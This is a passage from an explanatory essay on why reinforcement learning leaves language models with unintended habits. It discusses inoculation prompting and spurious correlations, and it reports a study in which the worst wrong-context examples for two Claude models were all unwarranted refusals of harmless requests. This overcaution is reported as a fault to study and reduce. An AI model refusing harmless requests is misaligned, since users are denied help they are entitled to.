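Even with coarse feedback, a learner doesn't have to copy everything, because it can compare many cases. A farmer who could compare hundreds of villages, some of which blew on their maize and some of which didn't, would find that blowing made no difference. Reinforcement learning makes comparisons like this whenever some rollouts contain a habit and others don't. So coarse feedback makes tics likely, but it doesn't make any particular tic inevitable. No training run tries every combination of features, though, so a weaker version of Oks's claim, that some tics will always remain, seems right.

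Murray and colleagues conclude, more hopefully, that if unintended habits have identifiable causes, developers can in principle fix them, as the researchers did with "I hope it is correct". They also searched seven models for behaviour in the wrong context, such as refusing harmless requests, and kept the 75 worst examples from each search. All 75 were unwarranted refusals for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, compared with only about one for Opus 4.5, from the same company. These aren't rates in ordinary use, because the search looked for failures, but such a large difference suggests that training a chatbot doesn't inevitably produce this kind of habit.

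Developers may also be able to separate traits that always occur together in their data. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes training a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. By requesting one of the two traits in the training prompts, the researchers could keep the model from adopting it as a general habit. Requesting capitals produced a model that wrote Spanish normally, and requesting Spanish produced one that wrote English in capitals, although no training example showed either combination. The researchers suspect that a model learns only what it doesn't already predict, and that it already predicts capitals when the prompt requests them. The method requires the developer to know which trait to request, so it is of little use against a habit nobody has noticed.

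Changing the training algorithm is a less reliable solution. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three training methods on data in which an irrelevant feature accompanied the right behaviour either 10% or 90% of the time. Models often, but not always, did worse at 90%, and no method was best on every task.

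Fixing one habit at a time can't settle the disagreement, because Oks could always point to the next one. A better test would be to run the same search on successive models from one developer and count the distinct habits it finds. If better data and rewards steadily reduced the count, that would favour the view that these habits are faults in the set-up. Oks's view would be favoured if new habits kept replacing old ones.
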